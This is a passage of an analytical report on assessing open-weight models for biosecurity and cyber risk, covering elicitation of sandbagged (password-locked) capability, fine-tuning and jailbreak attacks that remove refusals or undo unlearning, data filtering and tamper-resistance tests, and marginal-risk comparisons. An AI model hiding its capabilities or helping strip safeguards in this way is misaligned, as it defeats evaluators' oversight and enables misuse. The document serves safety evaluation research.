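Later experiments use models that are harder to unlock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes a model whose answers and internal representations both change when the password is missing. The elicitation method has to work without the password, because an evaluator who knew the password would not need elicitation.

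In the experiment that matters most for the gpt-oss study, Jang and colleagues simulated its biology training on a model they had taught to hide what it knew. On questions marked as an evaluation, reinforcement learning made the model's answers less accurate, while supervised training restored the hidden capability. In some of their other experiments, on biology questions without a search tool and on coding, reinforcement learning left scores flat. The researchers had trained all these models to resist, and there's no evidence that gpt-oss did anything similar. But the maths result from Greenblatt and colleagues shows that reinforcement learning can also stall simply because the model almost never succeeds. Wallace and colleagues tried supervised training only in cybersecurity, so their flat biology scores are weaker evidence that they had found the model's limit than if a second method had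 stalled at the same level.

A developer could test its own elicitation methods before relying on them. It could hide a known capability behind a password in a copy of its model, give the copy to its elicitation team without the password, and see how much of the capability the team recovers. If the team recovers only half, the developer should put little trust in a low score from the same team on the real model. The test is imperfect because a password may be easier to get around than whatever limits the real model, but failing it would be strong evidence that the team's methods are inadequate.

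### Can changing the weights stand in for better prompts?

An assessor with limited time has to choose between looking for better prompts and modifying the weights. Che and colleagues compared the two on 65 versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They applied five prompting attacks and six that changed the model's weights or internal activations.

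For each model, they compared the better of two kinds of fine-tuning with the best of five prompting attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models, and the difference was sometimes large. One model scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing would give about 25%. The best prompting attack raised this to only 28%, so an assessor who relied on prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best modification raised it to 66%, close to the 70% the model had scored before unlearning.

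The researchers then tried attacks from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat these attacks on 60 of the 65 models. This is still a good record, but five exceptions are too many to call fine-tuning an upper bound on what prompts can achieve. The estimate was less accurate against the new attacks, which is a reason for caution about relying on known methods in general.

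The original Llama model, before any unlearning, was another exception. The best prompting attack raised its score from 70% to 75%, while the best modification reached only 71%. Fine-tuning probably had little to restore because nobody had suppressed the model's knowledge, while a better prompt still helped elicit it. People with the weights can use both methods, so an assessor should modify the model first and then look for prompts that work well on the modified version.

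These results all come from one fairly small model and mostly concern suppressed knowledge. Che and colleagues found the same tendency in nine versions of the model that differed in their refusal training, but nine is not many. Their results are most useful as evidence against testing with prompts alone. They also found that adding modification attacks to the tests improved predictions of the worst that users could do by prompting a hosted model, whose weights they can't reach. The correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when they used four attacks as predictors.

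### What repeated attempts add

An attacker can also get more out of a model by asking again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each try, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A model that looks nearly useless when tested with one try per task could therefore succeed about two times in three for a user willing to try 20 times.

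But tries are rarely independent. They come from the same weights, so if the model doesn't know something essential, it will probably fail for the same reason every time. An average of 5% per try can also hide large differences between tasks. The table compares three sets of tasks that all have this average.

| Number of tries | Every task has a 5% chance per try | Half the tasks have a 10% chance, half have none | 5% of tasks always succeed, the rest never do |
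|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 5% |

With one try per task, an assessor couldn't tell these cases apart. Several tries at each task would show which is closest.

Wallace and colleagues allowed for this problem when they estimated how much repeated tries could improve gpt-oss's results on professional hacking challenges. They replaced *k* in the formula with *k*^α, where α measures how much each extra try is worth. If α is 1, the tries are independent. If it is 0.5, 20 tries count as only about 4.5 independent ones, so a 5% chance of success per try gives about a 20% chance overall instead of 64%. After fitting the curve to their results, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the challenges.

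The figure is an extrapolation, so it is best read as "hundreds". Wallace and colleagues think that many attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced group working in private, such as one searching open-source code for flaws. Needing that many would probably deter someone who wanted to attack a live system without being noticed.

Repeated attempts are only useful if the attacker can recognise a success. That is easy in a hacking challenge, where the attacker either obtains the program's hidden text or doesn't. Someone with 20 answers to a laboratory problem may have to test each one in the lab. If each test takes two weeks, testing them one after another takes 40 weeks, even though the model wrote all 20 answers in minutes.

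A user who can't check a model's answers can sample several and pick the most common one. Wallace and colleagues tried this on their multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and found that more votes did not improve the score. Voting helps only on questions where the right answer is already the most common. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. With enough votes, the most common answer will be wrong nearly every time. But a user who could recognise the right answer would see it at least once in five independent tries about 83% of the time.

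So the flat result shows only that voting didn't help on that test, not that repetition is useless in biology. An assessor should report the score from a single try, the score when success on any of several tries counts, and roughly how much time and money a real user would need to find the successful try. The gap between the two scores will matter more in cybersecurity than in biology as long as laboratory work remains slow.

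### Whether expert training overstates the risk from novices

One reasonable objection to all this effort is that OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns meaningful help to novices, who can't run reinforcement learning or assemble specialist training data. If a developer holds back a model because of what its best engineers got out of it, scientists and security researchers lose a useful tool over something few novices could do.

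Only one skilled party has to modify the weights, because it can then publish them for everyone else. In May 2026, The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reported one toolmaker's own count of more than 3,500 modified models made with his software and 13 million downloads of them. Downloads don't measure how many people use the models, and he may have reason to advertise a large number, but even a tenth of that figure would be 1.3 million downloads.

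Those versions had their refusals removed but, as far as the count shows, had not been trained in biology. Removing refusals is cheap, and many people want the result for harmless reasons. Worst-case training is expensive, and a group that did it to prepare an attack would have good reason not to publish the weights. Published weights with such training are more likely to come from a company or laboratory that improved a model for legitimate research, like the biology start-up in METR's example. The reply is therefore very strong for refusal-free variants but only moderately strong for worst-case fine-tuned ones. For gpt-oss, the difference between the two was small because removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for nearly all the improvement.

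The part of the objection that remains is mostly about physical barriers. Weights don't supply materials, equipment or hands-on skill, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with language models completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices without them. Some barriers can also be strengthened. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, recommend that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and that governments oversee laboratories that people can operate remotely. They argue that such checks are harder to get around with AI than protections inside a model.

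These barriers are a good reason to doubt that a high test score means a novice could make a weapon, but they don't justify putting less effort into elicitation, which is supposed to measure only the model. Developers also risk counting the barriers twice. A developer that set its threshold high because laboratory work is difficult shouldn't use the same difficulty to excuse a model that exceeds the threshold.

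A better test would have experts train the model and novices use the resulting variant for harmless laboratory tasks. That would measure the case the objection is about, a novice using a model that somebody else has improved. It would be slow and expensive, as the eight-week trial was, so it probably makes sense only for models that come close to the threshold on cheaper tests. It would also provide little evidence about trained biologists, who face fewer of the physical barriers and to whom the objection never applied.

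### How long an assessment stays valid

The scores in an assessment show what a model could do with the elicitation methods available at the time. After release, people can apply newer methods to the same weights. *Frontier Lag* notes that the UK AI Security Institute treats benchmark results as meaningful only as a snapshot. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that people may not notice a released model has crossed a dangerous threshold until someone has misused it.

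New tools are the most obvious source of later gains, but newer models can also help. Greenblatt and colleagues found that poor examples limited how much capability supervised training could recover, and a stronger model released a year later may write better examples than the original assessor had. This doesn't always work, and examples from a stronger OpenAI model did little to improve gpt-oss's performance in cybersecurity. But the assessor can't know in advance which old models will benefit.

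Attackers may also come to need less skill. Righetti and colleagues tested this with Evo 2, an open-weight model for genetic sequences. Its developers had left certain viruses out of the training data as a safeguard. One of the three researchers, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used the coding agent Claude Code to retrain the model and partly undo that safeguard. This took a weekend and cost about $760, whereas a biosecurity expert had earlier needed several weeks to do much the same thing.

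The comparison exaggerates the agent's contribution, because the engineer could use published code that the expert did not have. No control group did the work without an agent, and the engineer had worked in AI, so was not a novice at training models. The result was also modest. The retrained model got better at predicting viruses from its new training data, but the improvement on viruses it had not seen was smaller and could have been due to chance. Righetti and colleagues consider the present risk low, partly because other public models already do better.

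Even so, the experiment is a problem for assessors who assume that an attacker needs expertise in both machine learning and the dangerous subject. The agent supplied much of the subject expertise and did most of the technical work. Two years earlier, an assessor might reasonably have ruled out the threat from one engineer working alone for a weekend.

How long an assessment stays valid depends on how far below the threshold the model scored and how fast elicitation improves. If a model scored 10 points below the threshold and better methods added 4 points a year, the conclusion would hold for two and a half years. Falling costs can also make an assessment outdated. If a million-dollar training effort halved in price every year, it would cost about $31,000 after five years, and many more people could afford it. Both rates are hypothetical. Nobody has measured the real ones for biology, and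 progress may come in jumps, as it did when models learned to use browsers.

A developer can partly allow for later improvements in public methods before it releases the weights. It can test with better methods than the public has, as OpenAI did with its own training software, so that outsiders need time to match them. It can also state which assumptions its conclusion depends on, such as the skill an attacker needs or the absence of a particular tool, and when it will recheck them.

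If a hosted model fails a check, the developer could restrict access. The developer can't do that once the weights are published, but a failed check would still be a reason to be stricter with its next model, and would give DNA suppliers and public health agencies some warning. The release decision has to depend on a guess about the methods people will have later. If the developer can't defend a guess for even the next year or two, a score slightly below the threshold is not enough to justify release.

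## Safeguards trained into the weights and tests of their durability

Developers would have less to guess about if published weights contained a safeguard that survived modification. For example, if a model had learned little virology and nobody could easily teach it more, an assessor might test only a variant with refusals removed and skip the worst-case fine-tuned one.

But someone must first show that the safeguard lasts by trying to train the missing capability back in, which is most of the work the assessor hoped to avoid. Avoiding that work therefore depends on evidence from other models. If one kind of safeguard had held up every time researchers tested it, a developer that used it could reasonably do less testing of its own.

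### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge collection of text. Developers can filter documents on a hazardous subject out of that text before training starts. The model never learns their contents, so an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

Unlearning instead suppresses knowledge in a trained model. This takes much less compute than pretraining a new model, but it often leaves the knowledge in the weights, where fine-tuning can restore it, as Che and colleagues found.

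Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model resist later fine-tuning attacks. The developer simulates an attack during training, measures how harmful the model becomes, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have less effect. This can protect refusals or earlier unlearning, but it may work only against attacks similar to the simulated ones.

### Pretraining without the hazardous documents

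The best-known test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance*, for which O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For the others, they used Llama 3.3 70B to list key terms from about 24,000 biology documents, then flagged every training document that contained two or more of those terms.

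The strong filter removed every flagged document, or about one in twelve of all documents. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that a classifier labeled harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues still warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. A list of key terms can't distinguish a dangerous paper from a harmless one on the same virus, so the strong filter must have removed plenty of ordinary biology text.

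*Deep Ignorance* measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, so the paper dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also tested models on a version that never shows them the options side by side, and there the models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on biology papers of the kind the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text.) The filtered models remained resistant throughout. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner.

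One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia articles unrelated to weapons. The filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge from the same fine-tuning. Filtering therefore has an advantage over refusals, which harmless fine-tuning can remove by accident.

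### What 10,000 steps costs

A few dozen examples can remove a model's refusals, but even a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in rented computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. A group with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss could pay for at least 20,000 of these runs.

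The test also stopped at 10,000 steps, so it can't show what further training would do. O'Brien and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as an amount of training that their models resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues cite it as the most that recovery takes. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case and that other attacks would probably work better.

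Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, made a stronger claim in a University of Oxford press release (2025), saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That goes beyond the evidence, which shows only that fine-tuning on one collection of text, in four runs per model, was not enough to teach those capabilities.

The models were also weak to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, only slightly above the score from always picking the longest answer. Dombrowski and colleagues measured 73% for Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model of about the same size. The filtered models had less knowledge to lose than a current model would, and they had not been trained to follow instructions or work through problems.

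### When the prompt supplies the missing information

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at answering even with the abstract, which is a good reason to combine the two. But none of the safeguards, alone or combined, withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with each question.

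The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing when one abstract answers the question, but less so for a long project in which a novice would have to find dozens of papers, understand them and notice where they disagree. A capable model with a search tool could do much of that work even if its developer had filtered its training data well.

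An assessor should therefore test filtered weights with a browser attached and relevant papers available, because people who download the weights can give the model both. A closed-book test shows only whether the filter worked.

### Filtering in protein models

The UK AI Security Institute took part in the study by Maiwald and colleagues on protein language models, published in October 2026. These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and some have removed viral data from the training set as a safeguard.

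Righetti and colleagues had already shown that one engineer with a coding agent could partly undo this safeguard in Evo 2. But nobody outside the developer had an unfiltered Evo 2, so it was hard to tell how much capability the filtering had removed or how much of it the engineer had restored. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

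Filtering worked, and it mainly affected performance on viral proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The absolute effect of filtering also grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford (2026) had found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* when they filtered medical text from the training data of language models.

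The loss varied widely between virus families, though. At the largest size, a single family accounted for about three-quarters of the loss on the basic task of predicting hidden amino acids, and some families showed almost no loss at predicting mutations. A filter that looked effective on average would give little protection against those families.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored the lost performance at every size. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79. At one of the smaller sizes, recovering performance on the viruses of most concern took about a third of the computing needed for viruses that infect bacteria or are unclassified. The researchers don't count the cost of finding the sequences, which is reasonable here because most of them are public.

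Fine-tuning recovered some of the lost performance without the removed data. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed only 33%. The encyclopedia articles did not help the language models in this way, probably because they were unrelated to the task, whereas these measurements trained the same skill on different proteins.

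Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could rapidly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, and reached a similar conclusion about biological models in general.

### Halving the biology data in gpt-oss

OpenAI's evidence is less direct. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss, for which OpenAI had cut some biology data by half, with o4-mini, which had no such cut and does about equally well on general tests of science and mathematics. They first removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training data they had used on gpt-oss. If the cut had mattered, gpt-oss should have been unusually weak at biology for its general ability, but its biology scores were about what that ability would predict.

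Wallace and colleagues conclude that reducing the data was not an easy way to make the model safer, which seems right. Their suggestion that attackers might gain little by restoring the data is more doubtful. An attacker would choose the documents most useful for their purpose, including any that OpenAI's separate filter for hazardous material had removed, rather than a random half of a general biology collection.

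The comparison also lacks a proper control, because the two models differ in more than their biology data. Those other differences could hide a small loss.

### Why the results differ

The two filtering studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. O'Brien and colleagues call their result state-of-the-art resistance and Maiwald and colleagues call theirs not durable, but the amounts of computing are similar. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens. At roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, that takes about 13 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations). Maiwald and colleagues needed between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs for full recovery in their largest model.

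The protein model took between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens to recover fully, while O'Brien and colleagues tested theirs for only 305 million. If Maiwald and colleagues had stopped at 305 million, they would have found that their largest model had not fully recovered on that task either, and they might have drawn a more optimistic conclusion. The comparison is rough because the models do different things and the studies used different standards for recovery.

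The gpt-oss result differs mainly because OpenAI's cut was much less thorough. If 100 documents explain a laboratory method, halving the collection leaves about 50, and a large model can learn a method from far fewer. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly every document that mentioned the subject. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a result between these two. Anthropic's classifier-based filter reduced the part of a model's score on hazardous questions that was above random guessing by 33%. On a test where guessing gives 25%, that would lower a score of 70% to about 55%, a real reduction that still leaves the model with a lot of hazardous knowledge.

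Filtering is probably also less effective on models that can reason. A model that can't reason has to remember the answer to a question, while a model like gpt-oss can sometimes work it out from general biology that no developer would want to remove. Filtering should therefore reduce a model's ability to answer questions about specific facts more than its ability to troubleshoot, which depends on combining ordinary knowledge. This is a problem for assessors because weakness at troubleshooting was the main thing that kept gpt-oss below OpenAI's threshold.

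The kind of data affects how much work an attacker has to do. Public databases label protein sequences by virus, so the developer can easily remove the right ones and an attacker can restore them just as easily. Hazardous knowledge in ordinary text is scattered across papers, manuals and forum posts, which makes it harder both to filter completely and to collect. Some practical knowledge may never have been written down. The $50 estimate for *Deep Ignorance* doesn't include the work of collecting such knowledge.

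The effect of model size is the hardest to predict. In the protein study, the cost of recovery rose by a factor of about 9 to 16 from 150 million to 650 million parameters, and by a factor of about 3 to 6 from 650 million to 3 billion. If it rose in proportion to size beyond that, recovery in a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $26,000. If it rose with the square of the size, it would cost almost $9 million. The first sum would deter almost no serious group, while the second is near the top of a seven-figure budget. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and no one has run a comparable experiment on a language model anywhere near that large, so a release decision should not rely much on either figure.

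### Durability claims that failed

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, December 2024) gives assessors an older reason for caution about published resistance figures. It re-examined two defences whose developers had reported impressive results. RepNoise pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR is a form of tamper-resistant training. Its developers reported that it kept unlearned weapons knowledge from being recovered through up to 5,000 steps, in tests with 28 attacks.

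Qi and colleagues mostly used attacks that the original papers claimed their defences could withstand, and changed small details. The RepNoise tests had presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with five different random orders and found that this alone could make the defence fail. Using different training software for the same attack, slightly adjusting the training settings, and changing the format of the questions asked afterwards also weakened one defence or the other.

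These changes all take little ingenuity, and an attacker would make some of them by accident. Randomness is a particular problem for the defender. If an attack works in only one run out of five, the average result may look fairly safe, but an attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Assessors should report the most harmful run as well as the average.

The 28 attacks on TAR were mostly variations on fine-tuning, so their number made the test look broader than it was. The published abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced TAR, makes the more modest claim that the safeguard survives hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

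In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) later tested TAR and a newer defence against simpler attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Attack success rates, which had mostly been below 10%, rose to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights. Hossain and colleagues also found that none of the five defended variants they tested held up.

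Most of these failures involve defences that leave the hazardous knowledge in the weights and are meant to block access to it, so an attacker needs to find only one way around the block. Filtering has done better because it leaves less hazardous knowledge to recover, though it does nothing to stop a model from complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, but not for general tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance. An assessor still has to remove a filtered model's refusals before testing it for hazardous knowledge.

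### A defence that spoils the answers

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make the resulting model useless to them. His method trains a model to behave normally as released but to give fluent, wrong answers to hazardous requests once someone has removed its refusals. An attacker who can't tell the wrong answers from the right ones would have to check every answer, which is slow and expensive in a laboratory.

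Russinovich, of Microsoft, tried this on eight models, and seven met the criteria he had set in advance. In those seven, an automated judge found a fatal flaw in 51% to 90% of the answers to hazardous requests, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in the same models without the defence.

With 64 attempts per request and no outside help, Russinovich recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests on one model and considerably more on some others, and he doesn't claim that the correct information is out of reach. His main claim doesn't cover attackers who have another source of correct information, and the defence fails if an unprotected copy of the same model is already public. Wrong answers about dangerous materials could also hurt someone, and he says safe use would require closer control over what those answers contain.

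A defence like this could mislead an assessor. Russinovich deliberately left the model's knowledge in place and used WMDP's multiple-choice questions to check that it was still there. But if a developer removed the protected model's refusals and had experts grade its long written answers, the experts would find many serious mistakes and might conclude that the model knows little. A developer that adopts such a defence should therefore run its worst-case tests on the unprotected version, which it still has, and report separately how much the defence reduces the score.

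### What a durability claim should include

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to attacks they have defined and tested carefully. They compare this to how safes are rated. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not mean that the safe is impossible to open, and a buyer can decide whether 15 minutes is enough.

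A comparable claim about published weights might be that, with refusals removed and web search available, the model scores below 30% on a particular troubleshooting test, and the developer has set the danger threshold at 40%. The score would have stayed below 30% in all 50 fine-tuning runs, carried out on a total budget of $1 million by a skilled team that had no part in building the safeguard and chose its own data and methods. These numbers are invented, but each part of the claim prevents a mistake that is easy to make when relying on the published studies.

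A claim that a safeguard is durable has to name a specific capability, because a safeguard can protect one capability but not another. Qi and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on WMDP sometimes had no relation to whether it had lost a category of weapons knowledge. The claim should also state whether the model had tools or reference material, since filtered models that fail a closed-book test may pass an open-book one.

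The level should be an absolute score because a release decision depends on whether the remaining capability is dangerous. A relative result, such as a tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards, is useful to researchers but doesn't establish this. A strong model can exceed a threshold even after a good filter has removed a third of its advantage over guessing, while a weak model can stay below it with a poor safeguard.

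When developers report how much modification a safeguard withstands, they should give the amount in money and working time as well as in training steps. A step can involve a little text or a lot, and it costs more on a larger model. Developers also have to say where the training data came from, because collecting it may be the most expensive part of the attack for a language model and nearly free for a protein model.

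A safeguard can stop some people and only delay others, so it matters who the claim covers. Righetti and colleagues say that, in practice, filtering slows or deters adversaries rather than blocking them. A claim that covers only novices must assume that they get no help from coding agents and that nobody more skilled shares modified weights.

Independent testing is valuable mostly because outsiders try different things. The developers of RepNoise and TAR had tested their own defences at length, and Qi and colleagues broke them with minor changes. O'Brien and colleagues also designed most of the attacks on their own models, though they published the models so that others could try. Testers should know how the safeguard works, since attackers may read the same paper. They should also be free to combine methods, because fine-tuning combined with supplied text defeated every safeguard in *Deep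 Ignorance*.

An assessor could use a milder test if a claim has all these parts, but only for the attackers and methods the claim covers. For released weights, the claim has to cover the skilled attackers that worst-case fine-tuning is meant to represent. The filtering experiments fall far short of covering them, since each fine-tuning run cost less than $100.

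## Comparing a model with those already available

A developer can accept that skilled people could remove every safeguard from its published weights and still argue that the release would change little, because those people could get equally good help from other public weights or a search engine.

The usual form of this argument comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* defines marginal risk as the danger of deliberate misuse that released weights add beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. To estimate it, an assessor identifies a threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence that released weights increase the risk. The assessor should also consider how society could defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions behind the estimate.

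Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The study on biological risk included no evidence of marginal risk. It therefore left open whether a model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds anything to what people can find online, though this gap didn't make the study wrong.

Answers of this kind go out of date. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low, partly because they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in such a search with released weights. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported a test of a related skill, listed in its *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

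### Which variants to compare

How much a new model seems to add depends on which variants of the new and older models the assessor compares. For example, a new model might score 40% on a test of hazardous biology as released and 55% after worst-case fine-tuning, while an older model that is already public scores 42% as released and would score 54% after the same tuning.

| Comparison | New model | Older model | Apparent gain |
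|---|---|---|---|
| Both as released | 40 | 42 | −2 |
| Only the new model tuned | 55 | 42 | 13 |
| Both tuned | 55 | 54 | 1 |
| Only the older model tuned | 40 | 54 | −14 |

A skilled group could tune either model, so the best estimate of what the release adds for that group is 1 point. An assessor who tunes only the new model gets 13 points, and the other 12 are what tuning would have added to the older one:

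apparent gain = gain under equal tuning + improvement the older model missed

If the assessor always keeps a model's best variant, tuning can't lower the older model's score. Tuning only the new model can therefore overstate what the release adds, but not understate it. If the apparent gain is still small, the developer can be fairly confident that the model adds little. If it is large, the assessor has to tune the older model too before drawing a conclusion.

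Tuning only the older model to remove refusals is the more dangerous mistake. A developer could compare its own safeguarded model with a rival's refusal-free variant, get a difference of −14, and present that as proof that releasing its weights would add nothing to what is already available.

On a test of 100 questions, each of these scores has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a margin of about 14, so even the misleading 13-point difference could be due to chance. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one narrows the margin, but distinguishing a 1-point gain from zero would still take thousands of questions.

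### When only one of the models refuses

Now suppose the older model scored 42% because it refused 20 of the 100 questions and got 42 of the other 80 right. Without refusals it would score somewhere between 42% and 62%. A new refusal-free model that scores 55% could be anywhere from 13 points better to 7 points worse, so the assessor can't tell which model is more capable.

The new model's refusals distort the result in the opposite direction. If the new model refuses everything, it scores zero and looks 42 points less dangerous than the older model, even though someone could remove its refusals on the day of release.

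The released gpt-oss refused every question on Gryphon Free Response, a written test, and scored 0. Rival models refused some of the questions too, so Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used jailbreaks and sampled repeatedly until the models answered. The worst-case gpt-oss scored about 71.5%, within noise of all three open rivals. If the rivals' refusals had been left in place, gpt-oss could have looked like a large advance.

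OpenAI still didn't treat the models equally, because it trained the refusals out of gpt-oss but only used jailbreak prompts to get around the other models' refusals. Jailbreaks can make answers worse, so the other models may have been somewhat more capable than they appeared.

### How gpt-oss compared with its rivals

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It tuned gpt-oss for biology and gave it a browser, but did not tune the rivals. It also ran them without a browser, except on SecureBio's tests, where it tried R1-0528 both with and without one. To see roughly how much browsing might add to an open model, OpenAI also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently based on DeepSeek's R1.

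The worst-case gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, but not by much. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than R1-0528 at finding errors in protocols. On SecureBio's tests it scored about 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis. This is a common problem, since new models can come out during an assessment.

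Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities. The bias therefore runs against gpt-oss and makes it look as if the release added more than it did. A small gain despite that bias is good evidence for their conclusion that the marginal risk was minimal. (If OpenAI failed to bring out all that gpt-oss could do, that error would run the other way.)

A more equal comparison was between the released gpt-oss without browsing and the unmodified rivals. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

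The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where both the original and the tuned gpt-oss beat the rivals by a statistically significant margin, so OpenAI's biology training can't explain the difference. Weakness at troubleshooting also kept gpt-oss below OpenAI's danger threshold. The release therefore probably added something in an important area, although the model remained well below the experts.

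OpenAI did not have the capacity to fine-tune every rival. But most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and a developer can do both for several rival models. It could then fine-tune only the rival that scored highest. This would probably remove much of the bias at a fraction of the cost of fine-tuning them all, unless fine-tuning would improve a rival much more than it improved gpt-oss.

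### Why OpenAI also used a refusal-free o3

OpenAI's other reference in biology was a non-public, refusal-free variant of its hosted model o3. Wallace and colleagues treated it as an upper limit on what someone could get from the hosted o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a hazardous request into harmless-looking parts. Testing o3 with its refusals on would have repeated the mistake of comparing a model that refuses with one that doesn't. In cybersecurity they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

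Untuned rival models understate what was already available, which makes gpt-oss seem to add more than it does. Comparing it with a refusal-free o3 has the opposite effect, because real users had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. The first comparison shows a small gain and the second mostly shows none, so the true addition in biology probably lies between them.

A hosted model makes a poor reference by itself. The best hosted models are usually ahead of the best released weights, so if a developer could count all of a hosted model's capabilities as already available, almost any release would have a marginal risk of zero. A hosted model's provider can also still restrict access to it. Kapoor and colleagues are right that an assessor shouldn't assume hosted safeguards work, but the comparison has to account for how well they do work. Using o3 as a reference had a further justification, since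 OpenAI had judged o3's absolute capability to be below High.

### Small additions that cross a threshold

Suppose the best public weights score 30% and experts consider anything above 40% dangerous. Five developers then each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the last, so the scores rise to 33, 36, 39, 42 and 45%. Together the releases add 15 points, and the fourth crosses the threshold even though it adds no more than the others.

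None of the five models would show a significant gain over the previous one on a test of 100 questions. Each developer could honestly report that its model's score was within noise of the previous model's, as OpenAI did for some of its tests.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and recommends that companies or regulators set a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. For the same reason, Wallace and colleagues agree that open-weight releases should "consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk". Absolute risk is the danger a model poses regardless of what else is available. They judged gpt-oss partly by its absolute capability.

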